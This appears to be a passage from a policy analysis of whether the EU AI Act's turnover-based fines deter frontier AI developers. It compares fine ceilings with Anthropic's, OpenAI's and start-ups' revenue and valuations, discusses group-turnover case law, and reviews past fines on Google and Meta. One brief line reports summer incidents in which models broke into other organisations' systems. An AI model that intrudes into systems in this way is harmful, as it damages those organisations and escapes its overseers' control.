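Such motives reduce the gain that a fine has to outweigh, so the same expected fine can deter a cautious company but not a reckless one. Suppose the hypothetical developer values better security, easier hiring and a clear conscience at €60 million for each month it spends on extra safety work. A month's delay then costs it €73 million instead of €133 million, and an expected fine of €90 million is enough to make it comply. A rival that cares only about sales would still lose the full €133 million by delaying, so it does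 not comply.

Relying on such motives alone would be unwise, since they vary over time even within one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted slowdowns that cover all the leading companies and that outsiders can predict and verify.

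OpenAI also paused training in 2026. Axios reported on 30 July that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to do so. The Commission could not yet impose fines, though OpenAI knew it would be able to within days. The shock of the break-in seems a more likely cause of the pause than the Commission's coming power to fine.

### Has the AI Act already changed what developers do?

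So far the Act's fines can only have worked as a threat, which makes their effect hard to identify. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the year between the duties taking effect and enforcement starting as a grace period for developers to work with the AI Office. A company that prepared early might have wanted to avoid future fines, but it might equally have wanted to obey the law or reassure customers.

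The signatures on the code of practice are the most visible response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a financial reason to sign, since following the code probably lowers the chance of a fine. Signing also required less change than it might appear. While the code was still a draft, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared its safety measures with public documents from more than a dozen companies and found relevant passages for various measures. The comparison did not check whether the companies did what they said, but it suggests that the code partly consists of practices leading developers already claimed to follow. Where that is so, signing is weak evidence about the effect of fines.

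Meta's refusal to sign is hard to explain if fines drive signatures, because Meta faces the same 3% ceiling as the companies that signed. Fines may still deter Meta, however, if it intends to comply by another route. A company's conduct is therefore better evidence of whether it fears a fine than its decision to sign or not.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark that compares language models for use in German public administration, provides some evidence on conduct. Of its 39 models, 18 came from four developers that had signed the code. The signatories scored slightly better on transparency overall, but almost all of their lead came from one area, the rules for using and deploying a model. Companies that sell access to their models need such rules for business reasons anyway. The signatories were no more open than the others about their training data or computing costs.

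This result is mildly discouraging for the code, but it does not show that the Act has failed. The comparison dates from June 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone. It also measures public transparency, whereas much of the documentation the Act requires goes to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model. A developer could have become much more careful in its testing without scoring any higher.

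Published safety frameworks are also hard to credit to the EU. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), signatories of the code must give theirs to the AI Office, while California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. The Californian law therefore more directly explains why a company puts its framework online. The EU may have influenced what the framework contains, since a company has good reason to write one document that satisfies both the code and the law.

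The timing of some disclosures fits the threat of fines better. Anthropic gave the Commission access to Mythos less than two months before a refusal could have led to a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Commission early about the summer's incidents. The approach of August may have encouraged this cooperation. But Anthropic had other reasons to stay on good terms with the Commission, and silence about the incidents would have been risky even without fines, because the organisations whose systems the models broke into could have reported the break-ins. None of this cooperation required a developer to delay releasing a finished model to paying customers.

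## Young developers with small revenue and large valuations

The hypothetical developer could be fined up to €300 million, which is 3% of its €10 billion turnover last year. Last year's sales are a poor measure of what some real developers have at stake. Investors value Anthropic and OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars each, mostly because of the profits they expect, and a few other developers have raised billions while selling almost nothing. A fine of 3% of last year's sales may seem trivial to such companies.

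### The ceiling compared with the valuation

Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which cites a Reuters report on a draft of the company's prospectus. OpenAI's was $13.07 billion, according to *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026). Anthropic's initial public offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), published on 18 November. Private investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), published on 6 November.

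The French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Its annualized revenue reportedly reached about $400 million in early 2026, so its 2025 turnover must have been below €500 million. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion.

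The table shows the largest fine each company could face if the Commission decided a case in December 2026 using 2025 turnover. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) converted $17 billion into €15.1 billion. At that rate, €15 million, the lowest possible cap on a fine, is about $17 million.

| Developer | Turnover in 2025 | Ceiling | Money in hand or raised | Valuation | Ceiling as share of valuation |
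|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | $138 million | about $250 billion in hand | $1.5 trillion | 0.009% |
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion | $392 million | at least $133 billion raised in 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 0.03% |
| Mistral | under €500 million | €15 million | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | €11.7 billion | 0.13% |
| Safe Superintelligence | almost none | $17 million | about $3 billion raised by April 2025 | $32 billion | 0.05% |
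| Thinking Machines Lab | very little | $17 million | $2 billion raised in July 2025 | $12 billion | 0.14% |

The valuations of the three smaller companies may have changed a good deal since 2025.

The last column also shows how much a company's valuation would have to rise to offset the maximum fine, even if the fine were certain. If breaking a rule raised Anthropic's valuation by 0.009%, its shareholders would break even. The maximum fine is a larger share of valuation for the three small companies than for the two large ones, because it is never set below €15 million, however low a company's revenue.

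### Anthropic in detail

The maximum fine of $138 million is small relative to Anthropic's current business. The company sold $17 billion worth of services in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so the maximum fine equals roughly 18 hours of sales. Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so Anthropic gave up more than four times the maximum fine in one quarter to keep and win customers.

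Anthropic's cash reserves have grown even faster than its sales. Dina reports that it ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had $131 billion on hand by late October 2026. Nolan gives a higher figure of $146.6 billion for 30 September, but that includes a credit line. According to Anthropic (2026), the November share sale then raised about $91.6 billion, and seven companies, including Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Added to the $131 billion, this makes about $249 billion before fees and recent spending.

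The ceiling will soon be much higher, however. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. Oreskovic gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months, and 3% of that is $996 million. Article 101 refers to a full financial year, so the fourth quarter also counts. If sales stay at the third quarter's level, turnover for 2026 will be about $50 billion and the ceiling about $1.5 billion, eleven times as high as the one based on 2025.

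| Anthropic's maximum fine | Based on 2025 turnover | Based on estimated 2026 turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $138 million | $1.5 billion |
| Share of cash before the share sale ($131 billion) | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Share of cash after the share sale ($249 billion) | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Share of the May 2026 valuation ($965 billion) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Share of the November 2026 valuation ($1.5 trillion) | 0.009% | 0.1% |
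| Cost per share | 0.8 cents | 8 cents |
| Time needed to sell as much, at the third quarter's pace | 18 hours | 8 days |

The cost per share assumes about 18 billion shares, which is what a price of $83 and a valuation of $1.5 trillion imply.

A fine of $1.5 billion would still not threaten Anthropic's survival, but its managers would notice it. It is more than the company's operating profit in the second quarter, which Nolan puts at $974 million, and in the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Much of the cash is also already committed, as the company has agreed to spend about $895 billion over many years, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

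### Which year's turnover counts

For a fast-growing company, the maximum fine can depend heavily on which year's turnover the Commission uses, and Article 101's phrase "the preceding financial year" leaves the choice of year open.

In EU competition law, Regulation 1/2003 caps fines at 10% of turnover in the preceding business year, normally the last full year before the Commission's decision. In *Britannia Alloys & Chemicals v Commission* (2007), the Court of Justice let the Commission use an earlier year. Britannia had sold its zinc business years before the Commission fined it for a cartel, and had no turnover left. The Commission based the cap on the year that ended in June 1996, the last in which the company had traded normally, and the Court agreed that the cap should reflect a company's real economic situation.

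No court has yet ruled on what the phrase means in the AI Act. The Commission will probably favour the competition-law reading, which it knows well. A developer could argue for the year before the breach instead, because it would then know its maximum fine when it decided how to act. It could also argue for the year before the Commission opened proceedings, though the case for that is weaker. The choice of year would make a large difference to Anthropic's maximum fine.

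| Event that fixes the year | Turnover used | Anthropic's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Breach in autumn 2025 | 2024 | €15 million |
| Breach in July 2026 | 2025 | $138 million |
| Proceedings opened in December 2026 | 2025 | $138 million |
| Proceedings opened in January 2027 | 2026 | about $1.5 billion |
| Fining decision in 2027 | 2026 | about $1.5 billion |

The first row is based on Dina's report that revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, which implies turnover of about $380 million in 2024. That is below the €500 million threshold above which the percentage determines the maximum fine.

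OpenAI's ceiling will also rise at the turn of the year, though less sharply. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which implies a little under $7 billion in the second. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. If the fourth quarter matches that rate, revenue for the last three quarters of 2026 will total about $29 billion. The ceiling for a decision in 2027 would then be at least $870 million, more than twice the current $392 million. But annualized revenue had hardly changed in two months, and if a company stops growing, its ceiling levels off a year later.

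If the maximum fine is based on turnover in the year before the decision, a fast-growing developer has a reason to want an early decision, because the maximum can grow faster than the company discounts future costs. For example, if sales grow by 50% a year and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, the present value of the maximum fine three years from now is about two and a half times the maximum fine today.

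This reading is also useful because, if a breach helps a developer win customers, the extra sales raise the ceiling on its fine, though only modestly. A developer that keeps 40% of its extra revenue, as we assumed for the hypothetical one, earns €40 million from every additional €100 million of sales, while its ceiling rises by €3 million.

A company that broke a rule when it was small but was enormous by the time of the decision could argue that a fine near the ceiling based on its later turnover was disproportionate. A developer that expects this argument to succeed will give less weight to that higher ceiling.

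### Is a small share of valuation too little?

A fine that is tiny relative to a developer's valuation can still exceed what the developer gains by breaking the rules. Anthropic's maximum fine is $138 million, or about €123 million. The Future Society put the cost of evaluations and documentation at €1.4 million, so skipping them would lose Anthropic money on average if its chance of paying the maximum fine were even slightly over 1%.

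Launching early is worth more. We can repeat the calculation for the hypothetical developer with Anthropic's sales, keeping the invented figures of 10% extra sales and a 40% margin. Third-quarter sales correspond to $68 billion a year, so the new model would be worth

$68 billion × 10% × 40% = $2.7 billion a year

or about $227 million a month. If Anthropic expected a 30% chance of the maximum fine, the ceiling based on 2025 would cancel the gain from launching five or six days early. With the ceiling based on 2026, it would cancel the gain from launching two months early. So the complaint that turnover-based fines barely touch young developers is largely right about Anthropic's ceiling in December 2026, but would be much weaker against a decision in 2027.

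The complaint has more force if the gain from breach depends on a company's future and little on its present sales. This may be true of Anthropic's race with its rivals to use AI to build better AI. If executives believe that a few months could decide who wins, they will value those months at some fraction of the whole company. A breach that raised Anthropic's value by 0.1% would be worth $1.5 billion, about as much as the maximum fine on 2026 turnover, and one that raised it by 1% would be worth about ten times that fine.

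We don't know whether safety breaches could make a company more valuable. Missing paperwork almost certainly does not. But a company might become more valuable by cutting short the tests on a model that it then uses for its own research, if that research is as important as Anthropic tells investors.

Anthropic's market value also moves by far more than any fine could cost. On the first day of trading, its shares rose as high as $114.99, which briefly made the company worth over $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price fell to $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November after a one-day rise of 15.9%, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). That rise added about $260 billion to the company's value, more than 170 times the estimated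 ceiling on fines for 2027. Managers who own shares may reasonably care more about what moves the price than about the fine.

A valuation is not cash, but a company with eager investors can turn part of its valuation into cash quite easily. To pay a fine of $1.5 billion, Anthropic could sell about 18 million new shares at $83, which would dilute its existing shareholders by 0.1%. It might get a lower price if a serious safety failure had just frightened investors.

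OpenAI depends on investors more heavily. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and lost about $38.5 billion once all charges are included, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about $13.6 billion, 24 times Anthropic's, although accounting differences make the two hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The present ceiling of $392 million equals about four days of OpenAI's 2025 spending.

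A company that already loses billions may regard a $392 million fine as minor. But OpenAI has to persuade investors to cover its losses until it lists its shares, which Deutscher reports it plans to do in 2027. It would have to explain to them why part of their money was going to the EU. The fine would be less than 4% of the $11 billion OpenAI raised in November, so its size alone would probably not deter them.

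Revenue may also catch up with valuation as the industry matures. Because the ceiling is a percentage of turnover, its share of valuation depends only on how many times turnover the company is worth:

ceiling ÷ valuation = 3% ÷ (valuation ÷ turnover)

The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. That was about 210 times its 2025 turnover. The November valuation is about 30 times the estimated turnover for 2026. If the ratio of valuation to turnover fell to five, the maximum fine would be 0.6% of the company's value. The ratio could fall because sales rise or because investors lose confidence, and if investors lose confidence, the company might have more trouble paying.

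### Developers with almost no sales

The maximum fine for a developer without sales is €15 million, whatever its valuation. This is about 0.6% of what Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025 and a little over 0.8% of what Thinking Machines Lab raised in its July 2025 round. Either company could pay such a fine without changing its plans.

A €15 million fine is enough to deter a company from neglecting cheap duties, but only if enforcement is fairly reliable. If those duties cost €1.4 million, the chance of the maximum fine must exceed 9% for the fine to be a deterrent, compared with about 1% for Anthropic. But a start-up would probably test fewer models and might spend less on these duties.

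Delay can cost a start-up more than the maximum fine. Suppose one with no sales has €2 billion of capital and spends €60 million a month on staff and computing. If it needs an extra month for safety tests and most of its other work has to wait, the delay costs it €60 million. Complying would then cost more than the maximum fine of €15 million, even if the fine were certain. The fine could outweigh the delay only if the tests held the company up for about a week or less.

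The company's next funding round can add to the temptation. If an impressive early launch raised its valuation from €12 billion to €13.2 billion, the existing owners would gain €1.2 billion on paper, 80 times the maximum fine. They would lose most of this gain if the launch ended in a scandal, but founders who have to raise money within months may take the risk.

Few developers are in this position now, and the Act may not reach all of them. Safe Superintelligence announced at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company that puts no model on the EU market generally has no duties under Articles 53 and 55, so the size of the fine does not affect it. The low ceiling matters mainly for a start-up that is about to release a powerful model or has just released one. It may then take a year or more of sales before the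 percentage-based cap exceeds €15 million.

For most other fines in the Act as adopted, the maximum for a small or medium-sized company is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. Fortunately, Article 101 has no such rule. Under the EU's definition, a company with fewer than 250 employees and almost no sales can count as small even if investors value it at $32 billion, and the lower-of rule could reduce its maximum fine to almost zero.

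### Other ways to set the ceiling

Turnover is a practical basis for fines because companies already calculate it, auditors check it and it is never negative. Profit would be a much worse basis for young developers, since a percentage of a loss produces no fine. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025. Its net loss was $42 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge for financing that could later convert into shares.

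California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cap penalties at fixed sums. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a large developer fails to publish its safety framework or does not follow it. The RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 with maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the lower amounts before signing the act that December.

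Fixed sums are simple and avoid disputes about which year's revenue counts. But $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter sales. A penalty of that size might make a company publish a document that costs a few hundred thousand dollars to write, and penalties can add up if a court finds many separate violations. But $1 million would hardly persuade a company to postpone a launch. A fixed sum large enough to do that for Anthropic could bankrupt a start-up, and inflation and industry growth would gradually weaken it.

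SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied its largest penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model, so they could have applied to a developer that had not yet sold anything. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

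Deciding what to count is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise training compute as a test for which models the law should cover, and their objections also apply to fines based on training cost. Developers restart failed training runs, use other models to generate training data and improve a model after its main training, and it is unclear whether the computing used for each step belongs in the total. A small model can also be very capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics. If better methods make dangerous models cheaper to train, a fine based on training cost would fall as the danger grew.

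**Spending on AI research.** Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could instead apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research and development or on computing exceeds a set amount. They propose this as a way to choose which companies to regulate, not to set fines, but maximum fines could also be based on spending. Dina reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025. A maximum fine of 3% of that would be $220 million, compared with $138 million based on turnover. A start-up that spent €1 billion a year and sold nothing would face a maximum of €30 million instead of €15 million.

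If the maximum fine rose with a company's spending, a company that spent more on safety research would face a higher maximum, unless the law excluded that research. The law would then have to define safety research, and developers would have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety work. Computing costs are also hard to divide between research and serving customers, since companies can use the same machines for both.

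Fines could be based on the capital a company has raised, which would reach start-ups with no sales, though none of these laws does this. At three per cent of $3 billion raised, Safe Superintelligence's maximum fine would be $90 million. The measure makes little sense for established companies. Google can pay for its AI work from advertising profits without raising any capital, and a company may have spent the money it raised years ago. Developers can also lease equipment instead of selling shares to buy it. Anthropic has about $161 billion in equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom, according to Dina. A fine based on capital raised would not count these leases and would encourage developers to lease more.

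Valuation is the base that fits the complaint most closely, because it reflects the future profits that a breach might increase. But the same 3% rate would be far too high. It would set the ceiling at $45 billion for Anthropic, more than its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and at $960 million for Safe Superintelligence, about a third of the capital it had raised. A rate of 0.1% would lower those ceilings to $1.5 billion and $32 million.

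Even with a lower rate, the Commission would have to choose a valuation. Anthropic's market value ranged from about $1.3 trillion to $2.1 trillion in its first two weeks of trading. News of an investigation could lower the share price and so reduce the maximum fine. A private company's valuation comes from negotiations with a few investors, and others may disagree with it. Deutscher reports that before the share sale, several of Anthropic's investors thought $1.5 trillion was unrealistic, and one reportedly suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion.

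EU legislators could keep the turnover-based limit and raise the €15 million minimum ceiling only for models with systemic risk. If the new minimum were €150 million, the start-up with €2 billion of capital would face a maximum fine equal to two and a half months of its spending, so the fine could outweigh a delay of several weeks. Companies with a turnover above €5 billion would not be affected, because 3% of their turnover already exceeds €150 million. The change would be hardest on non-profits and small open-source developers with models in the systemic-risk class, which would have to rely on the Commission's duty to keep fines proportionate.

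## Large groups and fines as a cost of doing business

Under the 3% rule, the maximum fine in a December 2026 decision would be $138 million for Anthropic and about $21.5 billion for Amazon. Amazon's maximum is higher because it also runs online shops and a large cloud computing business, even though it is not the more advanced AI developer.

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all train general-purpose models but earn most of their revenue from other businesses. If the Commission can count that revenue as turnover, the maximum fine is no longer small. Critics usually complain that such groups treat fines as a cost of doing business and pay them without changing what they do.

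### What 3% means for the largest groups

The table uses the groups' published accounts for 2025. Microsoft's figures are for its financial year, which ended in June 2025.

| Group | Turnover | Ceiling | Net profit | Ceiling as share of profit | Capital spending | Ceiling as share of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $403 billion | $12.1 billion | $132 billion | 9% | $91 billion | 13% |
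| Meta | $201 billion | $6.0 billion | $60 billion | 10% | $72 billion | 8% |
| Microsoft | $282 billion | $8.5 billion | $102 billion | 8% | $88 billion | 10% |
| Amazon | $717 billion | $21.5 billion | $78 billion | 28% | $131 billion | 16% |

A fine decided in December 2026 would probably be based on Microsoft's sales in its financial year to June 2026. Sales in the first half of that year came to $159 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $9.5 billion if the second half was similar. None of the groups reports its spending on AI separately. Most of their capital spending now goes on data centres and computing equipment, but Amazon's also covers warehouses.

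The maximum fine would cost Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft roughly a month's profit, but it would cost Amazon more than three months' profit because Amazon's profit margin is lower. Amazon keeps about 11 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, while Alphabet keeps about 33.

Fines of this size could outweigh most of the gains from breach discussed so far. A month's delay cost the hypothetical developer €133 million. If it cost Alphabet the same, a little over a 1% chance of the maximum fine would make waiting cheaper. Alphabet might value the month more highly, since a rival's chatbot could draw people away from Google's search engine. But even if the delay cost it 1% of a year's profit, about $1.3 billion, an 11% chance of the maximum fine would cancel the gain from breach.

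### Whose turnover counts

These ceilings are correct only if the Commission may count the whole group's turnover, which Article 101 does not settle. The version that the Commission publishes as in force since 27 July 2026 limits fines on providers to 3% of "their annual total worldwide turnover". It does not use "undertaking", the EU competition law term for an economic unit that may consist of several companies.

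Suppose a group with a turnover of €200 billion develops its models in a subsidiary with a turnover of €2 billion. The last column shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be to cancel out a gain of €133 million.

| Turnover that counts | Ceiling | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group's | €6 billion | 2.2% |
| The subsidiary's | €60 million | none is high enough |
| That of a new subsidiary with no sales | €15 million | none is high enough |

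The dispute matters less where the parent company develops the model and puts it on the market, because most of the group's sales may then count under either reading. It also usually doesn't affect minority investors. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, which would not normally make the two companies one undertaking. Alphabet's and Amazon's minority stakes in Anthropic do not add their turnover to Anthropic's.

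#### The ILVA judgment

The leading case on group turnover outside competition law concerns ILVA, a Danish furniture chain. ILVA had kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers, which Danish prosecutors said broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. They asked for a fine of about €201,000, calculated partly from the turnover of ILVA's parent group. The trial court considered only ILVA's turnover, found the company negligent, and fined it about €13,400. The prosecutors appealed, and the appeal court asked the Court of Justice whose turnover it should use.

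The Court of Justice of the EU's *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)* (2025) holds that if a company is part of an undertaking, the ceiling on a GDPR fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking. The GDPR's higher ceiling is 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater. ILVA's turnover was about €241 million and its group's was about €881 million, so the judgment would raise ILVA's ceiling from €20 million to about €35 million.

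The ceiling hardly mattered to ILVA, because the prosecutors wanted a fine about a hundred times smaller than even the lower possible ceiling. Under the judgment, setting the ceiling and setting the fine are separate steps, but group membership matters in both. A fine has to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and a court can judge this only if it considers the fined company's real economic capacity, taking into account the undertaking it belongs to.

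#### Does the same rule apply to AI models?

The argument for counting only the subsidiary's turnover starts with the wording. The GDPR sets its percentage for "an undertaking", and recital 150, part of its explanatory introduction, refers to the competition-law meaning of that term. The Court relied on both. Article 101 of the AI Act contains neither the term nor the reference. The Act's Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems, applies its percentages to "an undertaking", so the legislators knew how to write such a rule. The Act also defines a provider as a "natural or legal person" or other body that develops a model, and a corporate group is not a legal person.

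The 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, give this side another argument. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Office supervises AI systems built on general-purpose models if the same provider develops both, or if the two providers "form part of the same undertaking". That wording makes little sense if "provider" already means the whole undertaking. The legislators also considered corporate groups when drafting the amendments, and the Parliament wanted the provision to cover a "group of undertakings", according to Mondaq, but they didn't change the wording on turnover in Article 101.

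On the other hand, Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", the same words the Court interpreted in ILVA. If only the subsidiary's turnover counted, a group could also keep its ceiling at €15 million by releasing its models through a company with hardly any sales, and courts are reluctant to read a law in a way that makes it easy to avoid.

The European Commission has already made a similar argument under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) imposed fines of €120 million on the provider of the social network X. X objected that the DSA places its duties on a "provider", not an "undertaking". The Commission replied that a provider can be a whole economic unit, including a controlling shareholder, because a subsidiary that only follows instructions cannot ensure compliance by itself.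 It treated X's Irish company, two parent companies and Elon Musk personally as one provider.

This precedent is weaker for AI models than it looks. The Commission could interpret "provider" broadly and count group turnover because the DSA does not define "provider" and defines turnover by reference to the undertaking. The AI Act defines "provider" but has no such definition of turnover. The Commission could not easily have used its implementing regulation to fill that gap, since the regulation deals with procedure and contains no rule on group turnover.

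X.AI Holdings, one of the parent companies, is also challenging the broad reading and has asked the EU's General Court to annul the X decision. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), it argues that "provider" does not cover every company linked by shareholdings, and that competition law's concept of a single economic unit does not apply in DSA cases. If the court agrees, the Commission will find it very hard to apply the concept to AI models, where the legal wording gives it less support.

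The Commission will probably count the whole group anyway, and it has a reasonable chance of winning in court. A reasonable chance may be enough for deterrence. If the group in the example thinks there is only a 10% chance that its whole turnover counts, the average ceiling it faces is still

10% × €6 billion + 90% × €60 million = €654 million

which is nearly eleven times the subsidiary's ceiling.

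Even on the narrow reading, the parent's wealth could affect the fine. Following ILVA, the Commission could argue that €20 million would not dissuade a subsidiary with a rich parent, and fine it close to the €60 million ceiling.

The X case also shows why ceilings should not get too much attention. X did not give the Commission the turnover of Musk's other businesses, and the Commission set the fines without it. The fines were below the DSA's 6% limit even on X Holdings' turnover alone. According to Eunews (2025), the Commission said it had based the amount on the nature of the breaches, not on total turnover. Under the broad reading, the Commission made all four parties liable for the full sum, but that reading apparently did not affect the amount.

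### What Google did after four fines

Large technology companies have already paid fines as large, relative to turnover, as the AI Act's maximum. Their conduct afterwards is a better test of the complaint that fines are just a "cost of doing business" than the size of the fines.

| Fine | Amount | Share of group turnover in the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, EU competition law, 2004 | €497 million | 1.9% |
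| Google, shopping search, 2017 | €2.42 billion | 3.0% |
| Google, Android, 2018 | €4.34 billion | 4.6% |
| Facebook (now Meta), US privacy settlement, 2019 | $5 billion | 9.0% |
| Google, online advertising, 2025 | €2.95 billion | 1.0% |
| Apple, Digital Markets Act, 2025 | €500 million | 0.15% |
| Meta, Digital Markets Act, 2025 | €200 million | 0.14% |

In 2017 the Commission fined Google for placing its own shopping service above rival price-comparison sites in search results. It also ordered Google to treat rivals equally within 90 days or face periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of Alphabet's average daily turnover. Google met the deadline by letting rivals bid for places in the shopping box at the top of the page. Many rivals complained that this made them pay for visibility and brought them little traffic. In March 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Google was still favouring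 its own services in search, this time under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a newer law for the largest digital platforms.

The 2018 fine concerned Android, Google's operating system for phones. Google had required phone makers to install its search app and browser if they wanted its app store. After the decision, it separated these products in Europe and began charging phone makers for some of them. It later let people choose a search engine when they set up a new phone. These changes ended the conduct the Commission had objected to, but Google's share of European searches stayed around 90%. Users may have preferred Google, or the remedy may have come too late to matter.

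In a third case, about search advertising on other companies' websites, Google changed its contracts in 2016, soon after the Commission set out its objections and about two and a half years before the Commission fined it €1.49 billion. The General Court annulled that fine in 2024. The prospect of a fine may have contributed to the change, but so may the wish to end an argument over a practice no longer worth defending.

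The 2025 decision is the hardest to reconcile with the view that Google's earlier fines deterred it from breaking competition law in general. The Commission found that Google had favoured its own advertising exchange since at least 2014. If so, Google continued the practice through three fines totalling €8.25 billion. Google could reply that the earlier decisions concerned other products and that it considered its advertising business lawful. The Commission gave it 60 days to propose a remedy. In November 2025 Google offered changes to its advertising tools but refused to sell any of them, and it appealed the decision. A US court had found against the same business that April, so the offer was not a response to the EU alone.

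Google usually changed the specific practice that the Commission had identified, while protecting as much of its income as possible. There is little sign that the fines made it more careful elsewhere. A similar response from AI developers would be a poor result for safety, because the AI Act relies on them to look for risks that the Commission has not identified.

### Meta's $5 billion settlement

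The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order on how it handled users' data. The company settled in July 2019 for $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 turnover and 23% of its 2018 profit. Relative to turnover, this was three times the maximum fine under Article 101.

Facebook's share price rose by almost 2% on 12 July, when news broke that the FTC had approved the deal. The rise added around $10 billion to the company's value, twice the amount of the fine. Facebook had told investors in April that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion, so the price already included most of the cost, and investors were probably relieved that the terms were no worse. The rise therefore does not prove critics' claim that the fine was too small, but it does suggest that investors did not expect the settlement to damage the company's advertising business.

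The settlement also came with a 20-year order that required Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new product, accept an independent assessor and set up a privacy committee on its board. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally, and a false certification could expose him to penalties. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it left the company free to collect and use as much data as before.

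Meta said in early 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. If that figure is right, the order has cost Meta more than the fine did. The order could also affect daily work more directly, because engineers have to pass a privacy review before a launch, whereas the finance department pays a fine once.

However, a company can spend heavily on compliance and still fall short. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order, citing gaps that the independent assessor had found in its privacy programme. It also accused Meta of misleading parents about a messaging app for children, and proposed to ban the company from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta disputed the accusations and called the move a political stunt. Whether or not the accusations are correct, the FTC learned of the alleged gaps through the assessor that the order required.

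A recent Dutch case described in Fabbri (2026), *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, supports the view that orders do more than fines. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta for making it hard to choose a feed that does not rely on profiling. The court ordered Meta to change Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta complied, although the maximum penalty was less than 0.01% of its yearly profit. Fabbri argues that large platforms worry more about having to reveal how they work than about relatively small fines. Another possible explanation is that the change was cheap and affected only one small country.

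### Repeat offenders and share prices

Examples from a few famous companies are poor evidence, because a company that pays a fine and then behaves well gets little attention. Studies of larger samples have more mixed results.

In *Deterring Corporate Crime*, Simpson and Koper (1992) followed 38 American companies that had been charged with serious competition offences between 1928 and 1981. They found only modest evidence that past punishment kept a company from offending again. Most of the punishments were small by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a fine of several billion dollars.

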